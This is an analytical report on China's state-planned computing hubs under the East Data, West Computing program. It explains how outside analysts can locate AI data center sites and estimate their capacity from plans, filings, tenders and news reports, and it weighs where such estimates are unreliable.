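# China's State-Planned Computing Hubs and How Well Outsiders Can Locate and Size Them

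## What the national computing hubs are and who builds them

East Data, West Computing (东数西算) is a Chinese state program that steers data center construction toward designated regions, many of them in the energy-rich west of the country. In 2021 and 2022 the central government named eight such regions, called national computing hubs, and marked out ten smaller areas inside them, called clusters, where it wants the data centers built. The program was created because most customers for computing are near the coast, while land and electricity are cheaper inland. Artificial intelligence has since become the main reason to build, and several of China's largest AI sites are now inside the hubs.

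An analyst working for a foreign government needs to find out where China's AI compute is and how much of it there is. (Compute here means the amount of calculation that chips can do in a given time.) How much a published map of hubs helps depends on observability, meaning how well an outsider can find a site and estimate its size without the host government's cooperation. The map shows where officials want buildings to go, and some of the hubs cover whole provinces or groups of provinces. Companies still decide what to build there and which chips to use.

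### From a 2020 policy paper to "8+10+3"

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planner, issued guiding opinions on a nationwide system of big data centers in 2020. An implementation plan for the hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, followed in May 2021. The plan predicted that 5G and other new technology would push up demand for storage and computing. It also aimed to stop local governments from rushing to build at the same time and creating more capacity than was needed.

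China approved the western hubs of Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia in December 2021. In February 2022 the NDRC and three other central departments approved the remaining four, which the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *Four national computing hubs set to foster growth* lists as Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, Chengdu-Chongqing and the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area. *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West* (Jin, 2022) quotes an NDRC official who argued that large-scale growth of data centers in the east was unsustainable because land and energy were running short there. The official also hoped that building in the west would bring investment to poorer regions. The choice of locations was therefore partly regional development policy, so a region's selection is weak evidence that customers wanted computing there.

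AI became prominent in the program's documents in October 2023, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). The plan directed centers for "intelligent computing", the official term for AI work, toward the western hubs and places that already had an AI industry. Two months later, the NDRC and its partners issued implementation opinions on deepening East Data, West Computing and speeding up a national integrated computing network. The program now aimed to link data centers as well as influence where they were built. MIIT later based an interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, on those opinions, with the goal that public computing resources across the country should largely work together under common standards by 2028. The opinions also called for the hub regions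 to take at least 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, which would still have allowed up to 40 percent elsewhere.

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) continues the program. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that the plan calls for pushing East Data, West Computing further and for a multi-tiered computing system. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China interprets a phrase about coordinated layout and orderly construction as Beijing taking back control over where data centers are built. She says local governments had raced to build them to meet digital targets, often without asking whether the grid could support them or whether anyone would use them.

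A separate five-year plan for energy followed in June 2026. According to Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, the previous energy plan repeatedly mentioned "data centers", while the new one uses "computing power" throughout and treats it as an electrical load to plan for and connect to clean power. He argues that Beijing wants computing to use surplus wind and solar output. The largest concentrations of data centers on his map are in regions where grid operators turn away the most renewable power, and he expects Qinghai and Xinjiang to come next. Analysts can therefore use rejected renewable power as a guide to where to look. But this guide rests on a correlation and on a map that Ma's team drew from public sources, so it is little help in finding sites that nobody has publicized.

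In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for stronger planning and construction of "six networks", according to Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026). Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) lists the six as computing, water, the power grid, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. At a press conference that June, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao described the present computing layout as "8+10+3": eight hubs, ten clusters and three computing-electricity coordination zones, where developers plan data centers together with their power supply (*国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设*, 2026). Li added that market forces would play the decisive role in construction.

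### The hubs, the clusters and the three zones

The workloads and siting reasons in the table come mainly from CCTV News' *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (2026). The division of labor between east and west is also based on *东数西算加快云网与数据融合 天翼云架起云间高速* (2022) by Tianyi Cloud, the cloud business of the state carrier China Telecom. CCTV names nine of the ten clusters. The tenth is a demonstration zone where Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang meet.

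| Hub | Cluster | Province or municipality | Intended workload | Reason for siting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Hebei | Work for Beijing that cannot wait | Next to the capital; one-way network delay within 2 milliseconds |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu | Anhui | General, AI, supercomputing and quantum capacity for sale to regional industry | Dense population and industry nearby |
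| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta demonstration zone | Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang | Real-time services such as video and online shopping | Closeness to users |
| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Guangdong | Processing of data from Hong Kong and Macao, with results sent back | Access to cross-border customers |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu | Sichuan | Real-time services for the region | Large cities, renewable energy, favorable climate |
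| Chengdu-Chongqing | Chongqing | Chongqing | Local industry, with some model training passed on to Xinjiang | As for Tianfu |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Inner Mongolia | Storage, backup, offline analysis and AI training | Wind and solar power, cold air |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Guizhou | Storage, backup and offline analysis | Hydropower, mild temperatures, caves for natural cooling |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Gansu | Training of large models | The NDRC's general case for the west: land and energy |
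| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Ningxia | Work for the east that can tolerate delay | Dry desert wind, average temperature of 8.8 °C |

The division of work between the hubs is less neat in practice than CCTV's summary of urgent jobs in the east and slow jobs in the west. Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) reports that the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab has a network delay to Beijing of under 5 milliseconds, short enough for real-time inference (running a finished model for its users) as well as for training. The workload column is best read as what planners intended, which may differ from what a given building does.

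The three coordination zones are harder to identify because Li and Xinhua's September account of the layout gave only their number. Xinjiang is the strongest candidate. In *算力起势*, a report for the official Xinjiang Daily, 石 (2026) writes that Xinjiang is on the list of pilot provinces for computing-electricity coordination and enjoys the same policies as the eight hubs. 石 also reports that the National Data Administration (NDA), the data agency under the NDRC, chose the city of Hami to carry out the work. A company in Yiwu, a county of Hami, already supplies computing to the carmaker Changan in Chongqing, 2,000 kilometers away. However, a pilot province and a coordination zone may not be the same thing, and Qinghai is also a plausible candidate. Analysts who work from the official layout therefore still lack names for its newest entries, which are in the regions where Ma expects the next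 wave of building.

### Units and siting rules

Chinese officials measure the size of a data center in racks, engineers in megawatts, and AI researchers in operations per second or chips. A campus in Ulanqab owned by the data center company VNET can illustrate all of these measures. The research group Epoch AI tracks the campus in its directory of large AI sites.

IT power is the electric power available to only the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts it at 221 megawatts for this campus. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power, including cooling and other overhead, divided by its IT power, so a facility with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. China Daily's *31 data centers settle in 'Grassland Cloud Valley'* (2024) gives a PUE below 1.26 for data centers in Ulanqab. At a PUE of 1.26, the VNET campus would need about 278 megawatts in total,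 including 57 megawatts for overhead.

Chinese statistics measure the size of data centers in standard racks, each counted by convention as 2.5 kilowatts. The 5 million standard racks that the NDRC official reported in February 2022 thus amount to 12.5 gigawatts. Average power use per rack nationwide is fairly close to the convention. CAICT's *中国绿色算力发展研究报告* (2024), from a research academy under MIIT, reports that the 8.1 million racks in use consumed 150 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, an average of 2.1 kilowatts per rack.

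The convention of 2.5 kilowatts per standard rack can be badly wrong for a single building. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) lists several approved data centers that each have 3,000 standard racks and a design power of 18 megawatts, or 6 kilowatts per rack. An analyst who assumed 2.5 kilowatts would have missed more than half of that power.

Computing capacity is measured in floating-point operations per second. Official figures often use "P", which *全国一体化算力网加快建设* (刘, 2026) explains as a thousand trillion (10^15) of these operations. The international term is PFLOPS, and 1,000 PFLOPS make one EFLOPS. A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it calculates with. China reports its intelligent computing capacity, the official statistic for AI compute, in FP16, which stores each number in 16 bits. Nvidia's H100, a widely used American AI chip released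 in 2022, peaks at about 0.99 PFLOPS in FP16.

The last unit, the H100-equivalent, is the number of H100s that would match a given set of chips in peak operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus has 123,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 122 EFLOPS in FP16. The unit measures only speed, not the type of chip, and Epoch AI thinks the campus uses Huawei's Ascend 910C.

Computing power per rack can differ by more than a factor of ten between sites. Xinhua's *绿电赋能国产算力* (2026) describes a China Unicom park in Qinghai with 22,204 standard racks and 17,000 PFLOPS, or less than one PFLOPS per rack. According to Xinhua's July report on the network, a project under construction in Qingyang will have some 8,800 high-density cabinets and 108,000 PFLOPS, or about 12 PFLOPS per cabinet.

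Two of these measures also serve as siting rules. When the NDRC approved the hubs, it wanted clusters to keep PUE within 1.25 in the east and 1.2 in the west, and to fill at least 65 percent of their racks. The Beijing municipal government's *名词解释*, a glossary of official terms, defines this occupancy rate as racks in use divided by all racks. In its 2023 action plan, MIIT added closer scrutiny of new projects wherever overall occupancy was below 50 percent.

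The PUE ceilings help an outsider, because at a site that meets them at least 80 percent of the electricity goes to computing equipment. But sites may not meet them, and a figure of "below 1.26" for Ulanqab does not show that the city met the western ceiling. Officials probably wrote the occupancy rules because finished racks had not reliably filled up, so a count of racks built gives an upper limit on what is running.

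### Who does what

Central agencies decide which places get hub status, and they can slow or favor projects there. The NDRC and the NDA handle location, while MIIT writes the plans and capacity targets for the telecommunications sector. Funders outside these agencies pay for most of the buildings.

Local governments provide land, electricity and some cash. 廉 (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan (about $19 million) a year for computing and AI, including 50 million yuan in vouchers that customers can spend on computing. The city has also set up a 3 billion yuan industry fund. These sums are small compared with the capital cost of the VNET campus alone, which Epoch AI puts at $8.4 billion.

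Power matters far more. At Horinger, the state utility China Huadian built 360 megawatts of wind and solar capacity and ran a dedicated line to the data centers, according to the Xinhua article *算电协同（上）* (杨 and 张, 2026). This first phase brought the green share of the data centers' electricity to 43 percent, and Huadian expects two more phases to lift it above 86 percent. In July 2025, Ulanqab opened a similar project that also includes storage and uses the public grid only as a last resort. The city has since approved more than a gigawatt of additional wind and solar capacity for direct supply.

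The state telecoms carriers appear to follow the state's plan more closely than other builders do. China Unicom's park in Qinghai holds over 70 percent of that province's computing capacity. China Mobile says it is building in line with East Data, West Computing, and China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) puts the contracted scale of the carrier's AI data centers at more than 7 gigawatts.

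It is less clear whether the state's plan guided the companies or followed them. China Telecom began work on its Guizhou park in 2013. Tianyi Cloud says that it settled its own national layout in 2020, with storage and offline work in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou and real-time work near the big cities, and that the later hub plan closely matched it. Tianyi Cloud has an interest in saying so, but the dates support its account. In some places the state designated sites that already existed. This helps analysts, since older sites have records that go back further.

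Private companies build their own data centers and also rent capacity. Xinhua reports that by mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in Inner Mongolia, with combined investment above 200 billion yuan. Ma suggests that big Chinese technology firms rely on state-backed data centers as much as on their own. He offers this as one possible reason the top American firms outspent the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by roughly eight to one. If he is right, a firm's capital spending is a poor measure of the compute it can use.

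Several companies can be involved in a single site. VNET runs the Ulanqab campus, but Epoch AI believes that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use the chips inside. The company named on a building permit may therefore not be the one that matters to a foreign government.

### Ulanqab

Private firms have crowded into Ulanqab, a place the state picked. A China Daily report from Inner Mongolia places the city's data center parks inside the Horinger cluster, together with those of Hohhot, a different city farther west. No hub or cluster is named after Ulanqab, so an analyst who relied on the label and searched only around Horinger would miss what Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) calls China's largest intelligent computing base.

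Companies began setting up data centers in the city before the hub existed. The cloud provider UCloud was preparing one nearly ten years ago, and Alibaba Cloud opened its first there in 2020. Demand began growing rapidly in late 2023. Alibaba Cloud now operates almost half of the city's data centers.

Caixin Global attributes Ulanqab's rise past Zhangjiakou mainly to electricity at 0.30 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and adds that such prices can save a one-gigawatt data center 5 billion yuan a year. That saving implies a price gap of about 0.57 yuan per kilowatt-hour, more than Ulanqab's entire tariff, so the comparison is presumably with an expensive coastal city. Ulanqab's other advantages are its location 350 kilometers from Beijing and its average temperature of 4.3 °C. Planners created none of these advantages, but they did grant the permits for direct wind and solar supply.

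Reports of the build-out mix finished buildings with signatures. By the end of 2025 the city had attracted 84 projects with a total investment of over 500 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global. By late October 2026, 109 projects worth more than 700 billion yuan had signed up in a single development zone there, as Zhang (2026), in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging*, reports. Some of the largest are mostly plans:

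- The energy company Envision has opened a campus with a planned capacity of over 2 gigawatts and a design that allows for up to a million AI chips, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*.
- The AI developer DeepSeek wants to build a one-gigawatt data center and have part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. Oladimeji (2026), in *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China*, takes this from a Bloomberg report that cites people familiar with the project. Caixin Global already counts DeepSeek among the companies that have built there.
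- VNET's campus should grow from 221 to 700 megawatts of IT power by the third quarter of 2027, on Epoch AI's projection.

Electricity use gives a firmer idea of what is running. The local statistics bureau recorded 4 billion kilowatt-hours used by internet data services in the first half of 2026, up 85.2 percent from a year earlier. That is an average draw of about 920 megawatts, including overhead.

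Zhang reports 720,000 racks built and 460,000 in operation. If these are standard racks, those in operation represent 1.15 gigawatts, which is consistent with an average of 920 megawatts over a half-year of fast growth. The rack counts also put occupancy at 64 percent, just under the NDRC's 65 percent. Ulanqab was therefore running at roughly a gigawatt in 2026, while the three projects above alone would total about 3.7 gigawatts.

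The gap may close quickly. Caixin Global reports that a modular AI data center in Ulanqab can go from start to delivery in 100 days, compared with six to twelve months for ordinary construction in China and up to 30 months in Europe. A year-old list of sites here will be badly out of date.

### Targets and money to 2030

In September 2026 MIIT published a plan for the information and communications sector with a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by the end of 2030. That equals the peak speed of about 9.9 million H100 chips. The official count for June 2026 was 2,185 EFLOPS, according to China Daily's report on the plan, so capacity would have to grow about 4.5-fold in four and a half years, or about 40 percent a year.

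That would be a sharp slowdown from the 177 percent of the preceding twelve months. MIIT's earlier target, in its 2023 action plan, was 300 EFLOPS of all kinds by 2025, with 35 percent of it intelligent, or 105 EFLOPS. The official count passed that many times over. The 2030 figure looks more like a minimum that officials are confident of exceeding than a forecast.

Funding is even less clear. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NDRC was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers. According to The Next Web's account of the report, *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026), China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the network, sovereign debt would fund much of it, domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology,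 and the sites would form a single grid by 2028. Spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent would be additional.

A day later, Trivium China objected in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that the number had been public for 18 months. The NDRC, the NDA and MIIT had issued guidelines on national data infrastructure in January 2025, and officials at the launch had projected total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years.

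Trivium is right about the 2 trillion yuan figure, which may be older than the 2025 projection. In February 2022 Jin cited an estimate by the state broadcaster CCTV of more than 400 billion yuan a year for five years, which also comes to 2 trillion. Trivium's objection does not affect the rest of Bloomberg's story, because the 2025 projection, as Trivium describes it, does not cover the operators, the sources of funds or the share for domestic suppliers. But an analyst should not add the 2 trillion yuan to earlier announcements as if it were new money, or divide it by the price of a chip to estimate how many chips it will buy. The claimed value of the projects signed in one development zone in Ulanqab is already more than a third of that amount.

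## Building a list of sites from Chinese public documents

Spending totals don't show where data centers are, so an analyst has to find the sites by collecting the documents issued for each project, from the regional plan through to the start of operations. Different offices publish these documents, and an analyst outside China may be able to open only two or three for a given project because some Chinese government websites block visitors from abroad.

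| Document | Who publishes it | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central plan | State Council, NDRC, NDA, MIIT | Favored regions, national targets | Contains no individual sites |
| Provincial or city plan | Provincial and city governments | Targets in PFLOPS, PUE limits, some project names | Mixes goals with existing capacity, and local capacity with borrowed capacity |
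| Investment filing | Local development and reform commissions | Developer, location, floor area, budget, sometimes servers and chips | Records what a developer intends, with little outside checking |
| Energy-conservation review | Usually the same commissions | Racks, design power, yearly electricity use | Gives a ceiling, which the site may never reach |
| Environmental assessment | Local environment bureaus | Coordinates, land area, power lines | May cover the power supply and leave out the data center |
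| Tender or contract award | The buyer, on procurement websites | Chip type, quantity, price, delivery date | Buyers cancel tenders; bulk orders may have no site attached |
| Listed-company disclosure | The company, through a stock exchange | Investment, servers, customers, schedule | Unlisted companies publish nothing comparable |
| Completion filing | Local construction bureaus | Floor area and date of completion | An empty hall counts as complete |

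### From plans to addresses

Central plans are useful mainly as a source of search terms. The latest energy plan uses the term "computing power" (算力), so searching only for "data centers" (数据中心) will miss newer projects. Ma also points to "green direct connection" (绿电直连), which did not appear in the previous energy plan. It is a good search term because a dedicated power line needs its own approvals.

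Plans from lower levels of government contain more numbers, but they overlap. In December 2024, Ningxia adopted a plan for its hub, centered on the cities of Yinchuan and Zhongwei. Yinchuan's *银川市算力产业发展规划* (2025) followed five months later to help carry it out. Adding the city's targets to the region's would count the same capacity twice.

Chongqing's figures are more precise but just as hard to map, because they aren't broken down by location. In *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), the municipal government puts the city's "schedulable" AI compute at 30,000 PFLOPS in 2025, with targets of 50,000 for 2026 and 100,000 for 2027. It also wants the PUE of new data centers to fall from 1.3 to 1.2 over those years. Schedulable compute is presumably whatever the city's platforms can assign to users. Some of it may be in Xinjiang, since the plan promotes a scheme to bring Xinjiang's compute to Chongqing and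 supports a Chongqing computing base there.

石 reports that Xinjiang hopes to reach 60,000 PFLOPS by the end of 2026. The individual sites in the article are much smaller. One park in Urumqi has 1,021 PFLOPS in operation, although its operator advertises more than 5,000 by including outside capacity connected to its platform. China Unicom started work on a 16,000 PFLOPS project in Changji in late May 2026 and planned to open it in November. The project's manager said that Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer Zhipu had reached "intentions to cooperate" there, a much weaker commitment than a signed lease.

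Provincial governments also publish statistics and project lists. According to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026), the province had 284 operating data centers and 65.51 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025. It does not name the data centers, but the total can be used to check a list compiled from other documents. The Henan provincial government's annual list of major construction projects, *2025年河南省重点建设项目名单* (2025), gives the size and location of each project. It also states whether each project should finish, continue or start that year, an official status that most announcements lack.

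Addresses and power figures appear at the approval stage. In its 2023 list, the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization names the developer and address of each data center, sometimes down to a numbered land parcel. The first four developers on the list all have the same rack count and design power, so these figures are probably allocations they applied for, and the finished buildings may differ.

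Even when energy-conservation reviews are hard to find, other public documents can identify the projects they cover. The Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission's *北京市发展和改革委员会2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果* lists random checks on whether projects had complied with the review rules. One entry lists the second phase of a computing park in Fangshan district and the company behind it. The inspectors found no violation, but they carried out the check online, so they may not have seen a building.

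Environmental approvals can give precise coordinates for something other than the computing site. The 13th Division of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organization that runs its own towns and farms, approved the power supply for a computing park near Hami. Its approval, *关于第十三师新星市算力产业园源网荷储一体化项目环境影响报告表的批复* (2025), gives coordinates to a thousandth of an arc-second, or about three centimeters, but they mark the center of a solar farm. The computing park is at the other end of a power line about 11.2 kilometers long. The project's 50 megawatts of solar capacity is also a poor guide to the park's demand, because a solar farm of that size averages only about 10 megawatts over a year. The approval's title refers to a "computing industry park" (算力产业园), so a search for "data center" would not find it.

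A completion filing shows that construction has finished, but analysts need other evidence that computers are running, and inspection lists can help. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) orders energy-use checks for 2026 at computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, which is 2 megawatts by convention, and its annexes name the organizations to be inspected. A company on such a list probably has a facility that is drawing power.

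News reports on operating sites can be just as informative if the analyst separates what exists from what the developer plans. China Unicom's park in Qinghai, with 22,204 standard racks and 17,000 PFLOPS, covers about 300 mu (20 hectares), but Xinhua reports that only 80 mu are in operation. An estimate based on the whole plot would overstate the operating area almost fourfold. Xinhua also reports that the park generates 10 million kilowatt-hours of green electricity a year and uses 100 percent of it. That averages 1.1 megawatts, or about 2 percent of the park's design load of roughly 56 megawatts, assuming the conventional 2.5 kilowatts per rack.

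### Tenders and company disclosures

Chip names appear most often in tenders, because a supplier cannot quote a price without them. In December 2025 Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers for *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*. A company owned by Binhai county in Jiangsu wanted 48 servers with 384 H200s by the end of that year. A tender by Urumqi Jiangsuan described a 20,000 PFLOPS center with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chips and 4,500 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C. Reuters also found a chip named outside tenders, in a regulatory filing by a company in Hubei to install 128 H200 servers for China Unicom by March 2026.

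An awarded contract is much better evidence than a tender, which is only a request. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, marks which records are tenders and which are awarded contracts. One awarded contract is for four Nvidia A100s, a chip that the United States has restricted since 2022. The buyer was CAICT, which compiles many of China's computing statistics. The record also names the supplier, which was not an authorized Nvidia distributor as of June 2026. An analyst can use a supplier's name to look for its other customers.

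Bulk purchases are harder to assign to specific sites. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, which summarizes two long articles from the Chinese press, describes procurement calls by China Mobile for more than 9,200 Ascend servers. At four to eight chips per server, that is about 37,000 to 74,000 chips. The calls are very useful for estimating China Mobile's total chip count, but they give almost no information about how many chips are at any one site.

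Stock exchange rules make some companies explain their plans to investors. The energy company Nyocor intended to install 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s in Xinjiang or Qinghai, starting with 250 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. A careless list could count the project as 2,000 chips (the first phase), 5,000 (the full plan) or 7,000 (the two added together). These disclosures don't cover Huawei and ByteDance, two of the largest builders, because they are unlisted and publish no comparable figures, according to ChinaTalk.

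Suppliers sometimes publish the missing details to advertise their work. The cooling company Envicool announced in *英维克高能效数据中心冷却方案落地新疆天山北麓* (2025) that the second phase of a computing site in Yiwu was running, with 250 high-density racks and 7,000 PFLOPS. That is 28 PFLOPS per rack, more than twice the density planned in Qingyang. This is possible, since a rack holding three or four H100 servers could reach it, but Envicool named no chips and had reason to make its customer look impressive.

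### Bloomberg's investigation in Xinjiang

The best-known attempt to build a site list from Chinese public documents is Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, published in July 2025. Journalists combined investment approvals, tenders and company filings, and found 39 planned data centers, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, whose developers wanted to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware adds that the chips would require more than 14,000 H100 or H200 servers, and that a single state-owned site in Yiwu would hold about 70 percent of the capacity, or some 80,000 chips.

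Bloomberg consulted documents before sending a reporter to Yiwu. In its podcast *China's Got Big Plans for AI* (2025), James Mayger describes traveling there on a lead from the company's data team, which could confirm that construction was under way outside the town. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that at least seven of the 39 projects had begun construction or won tenders by June.

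Bloomberg's journalists could not confirm that the operators had the chips. Eight operators in Yiwu ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then canceled. The filings contained no explanation of how anyone would obtain hardware that the United States had not licensed for sale to China. People familiar with American investigations had not known about the Xinjiang projects and doubted that any smuggling network could deliver more than 100,000 chips to one place. Bloomberg reported no evidence that China had collected that many, or that smaller numbers of smuggled chips had gone to centralized sites.

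Other outlets dropped some of that caution when they repeated the story. Asia Business Daily's headline, *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, presented a planned purchase as complete, although the article questioned whether China could get the chips. An analyst who collected both headlines without reading the original story might record one as a plan and the other as a delivery.

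Xinjiang's later target suggests that the plan has not been carried out. About 80,000 H100s would have a peak FP16 speed of about 80,000 PFLOPS, but Xinjiang was aiming for only 60,000 PFLOPS across all its sites and chip types by the end of 2026. Unless the regional figure excludes the Yiwu site or uses a measure of speed that gives lower numbers, most of the Nvidia chips in the filings cannot be running there.

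The foreign chips named in developers' filings may never arrive, because the rules have since changed. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that new guidelines require data centers with government support to use only domestic chips, and to replace foreign ones in projects still under way. A 2024 filing that names the H100 may therefore still help locate a building without reliably showing which chips are in it.

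Even for a finished site, estimates of the chip count can be off by a factor of two. Xinjiang officials advertised a data center offering 24,000 PFLOPS to cities such as Chongqing, and Tom's Hardware relays a comparison equating this to about 12,000 H100s. The comparison assumes 2 PFLOPS per chip, twice the H100's usual FP16 peak. If the 24,000 PFLOPS were measured in FP16, they would equal about 24,000 H100s.

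### The Strider–SCSP count

A second investigation, *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), covered the whole country. It was published by Strider, a commercial intelligence firm, and SCSP, an American policy nonprofit. Strider searched open sources for facilities that Chinese texts call an "intelligent computing center" (智算中心) or "supercomputing center" (超算中心). It kept those that were owned by a Chinese organization, announced before March 2025, and linked by authoritative Chinese sources to deep learning, machine learning or similar work. For each one it recorded the name, address, status, dates, capacity and companies involved, where it could find them.

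The resulting list had 207 sites, of which 106 were operational and 101 only announced. Two were abroad, in Indonesia and the Philippines. Strider and SCSP put the combined capacity at over 750 EFLOPS and compared it with the official goal of 105 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2025.

More than half of that projected total, about 395 EFLOPS, came from sites that had only been announced. The other 350 came from operational sites, but Strider classed a site as operational if any part of it was running, and then counted the maximum capacity planned for all its phases. It expected many sites to take five to ten years to reach full capacity. The total also mixes figures for FP16 and FP32, a more precise format in which chips are slower, because the sources usually did not specify the format. The number of sites is also uncertain, since the report gives 184 in one place and 170 in another, while the two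 status groups add up to 168.

CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) puts the country's existing intelligent computing capacity at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, close to the Strider–SCSP list's total of 750 EFLOPS. But the list overstated the capacity of its sites, so it very probably also missed a large share of the country's compute. Its search terms would miss a big technology company's site if Chinese sources simply called it a data center. A CAICT official said in mid-2025 that MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centers of all kinds.

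### How announced projects shrink

Many announced sites never open. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that developers had announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 were running by the end of 2024. Some of the others were too new to have finished. But Reuters (2025) reviewed government procurement documents and counted 11 canceled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the following 18 months.

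State investment in the same documents rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, so cancellations increased while investment was also growing rapidly. These sums are rough, since two careful searches of Chinese tenders can evidently produce different lists. ChinaTalk reports that the magazine Caijing found at least 27.5 billion yuan of bidding projects by local governments and state firms in less than ten months of 2024, more than Reuters found for the whole year.

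Other projects opened and then stood partly idle. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Chinese outlet TMTPost that AI data centers supplied 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of 2024 and that customers used 560 million, about a third. A year later, four of Reuters' sources put use at 20 to 30 percent. CAICT found that use varied widely and said that centers led by local governments and state-owned investment companies in particular needed improvement. It also listed exceptions, including a center in the small city of Lichuan that was over 80 percent full within three months of launching its AI services.

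The list should exclude canceled projects but include idle chips, because their owner can put them to work as soon as customers appear. That may already have happened in Hami, where a local official told Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) that three clients were competing for one company's computing power. State media have a reason to promote such stories, but the low usage figures from 2024 are too old to apply to sites today.

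### Why local officials overstate, and what Beijing has done

Local officials, who have digital targets to meet and investors to attract, gain from announcing a large site and lose little if it turns out smaller. Tao writes that the central government explicitly endorsed building moderately ahead of demand and encouraged local governments to speed up construction with subsidies. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments expected state bodies to become the customers, so they built without studying the market. Some private buyers hoarded chips because they believed owning them would guarantee a profit, but they lacked the skills to run them.

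Chinese accounting makes it easy for a city to exaggerate its computing capacity without lying. The city can quote the capacity planned for a project's final phase, count capacity from another province, or report finished and unfinished sites together. For example, CAICT reproduces a March 2025 figure of more than 62 EFLOPS for Shenzhen that covers capacity "built and under construction".

Beijing has responded by making projects harder to start. In 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide assessment, tightened scrutiny of projects planned after March 20 and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects, according to Reuters. One Reuters source said new projects would need an agreement with a buyer of computing power and a minimum rate of use. TMTPost reported earlier that the NDRC had stopped approving energy quotas for new data centers, with possible exceptions for sites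 in the eight hubs that used Huawei chips. The NDRC also aimed to have at least 60 percent of the country's data centers in use by the end of 2025, according to Sixth Tone.

Some local governments now include performance requirements in their contracts. The city of Dezhou in Shandong required the winning bidder for a project worth about 200 million yuan to run it for at least five years and earn a minimum revenue each year. MIIT is working with the state carriers on a network to sell surplus computing power.

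These measures should make newer documents more reliable, since projects approved in 2026 had to pass tests that those from 2023 did not. But they also give developers new reasons to misrepresent their projects. A company may get a friendly state firm to sign as a buyer, or promise to use Huawei chips to obtain an energy quota.

### Removing duplicates and grading entries

A usable list needs one entry for each physical site, and most of the work is in merging documents that describe the same place.

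1. Record every company connected with a site, including the developer, operator, chip owner and main customer. Otherwise VNET's campus in Ulanqab could appear once under VNET and again under ByteDance.
2. Match documents by project code where possible. China's online approval system gives each investment project a single code that its later approvals should carry. If the code is missing, compare the land parcel, address or coordinates, and only then the name. The Chinese word for cluster, 集群, can refer to one of the ten official areas, a single computing park or a group of networked chips.
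3. Keep construction phases apart, and check whether the figure for a later phase already includes the earlier ones.
4. Take out capacity that a trading platform has borrowed. Shanghai's platform listed more than 18,000 PFLOPS in July 2025, some of it in Xinjiang and Hunan. Wuxi's listed 3,555 PFLOPS, including 524 from outside the city.
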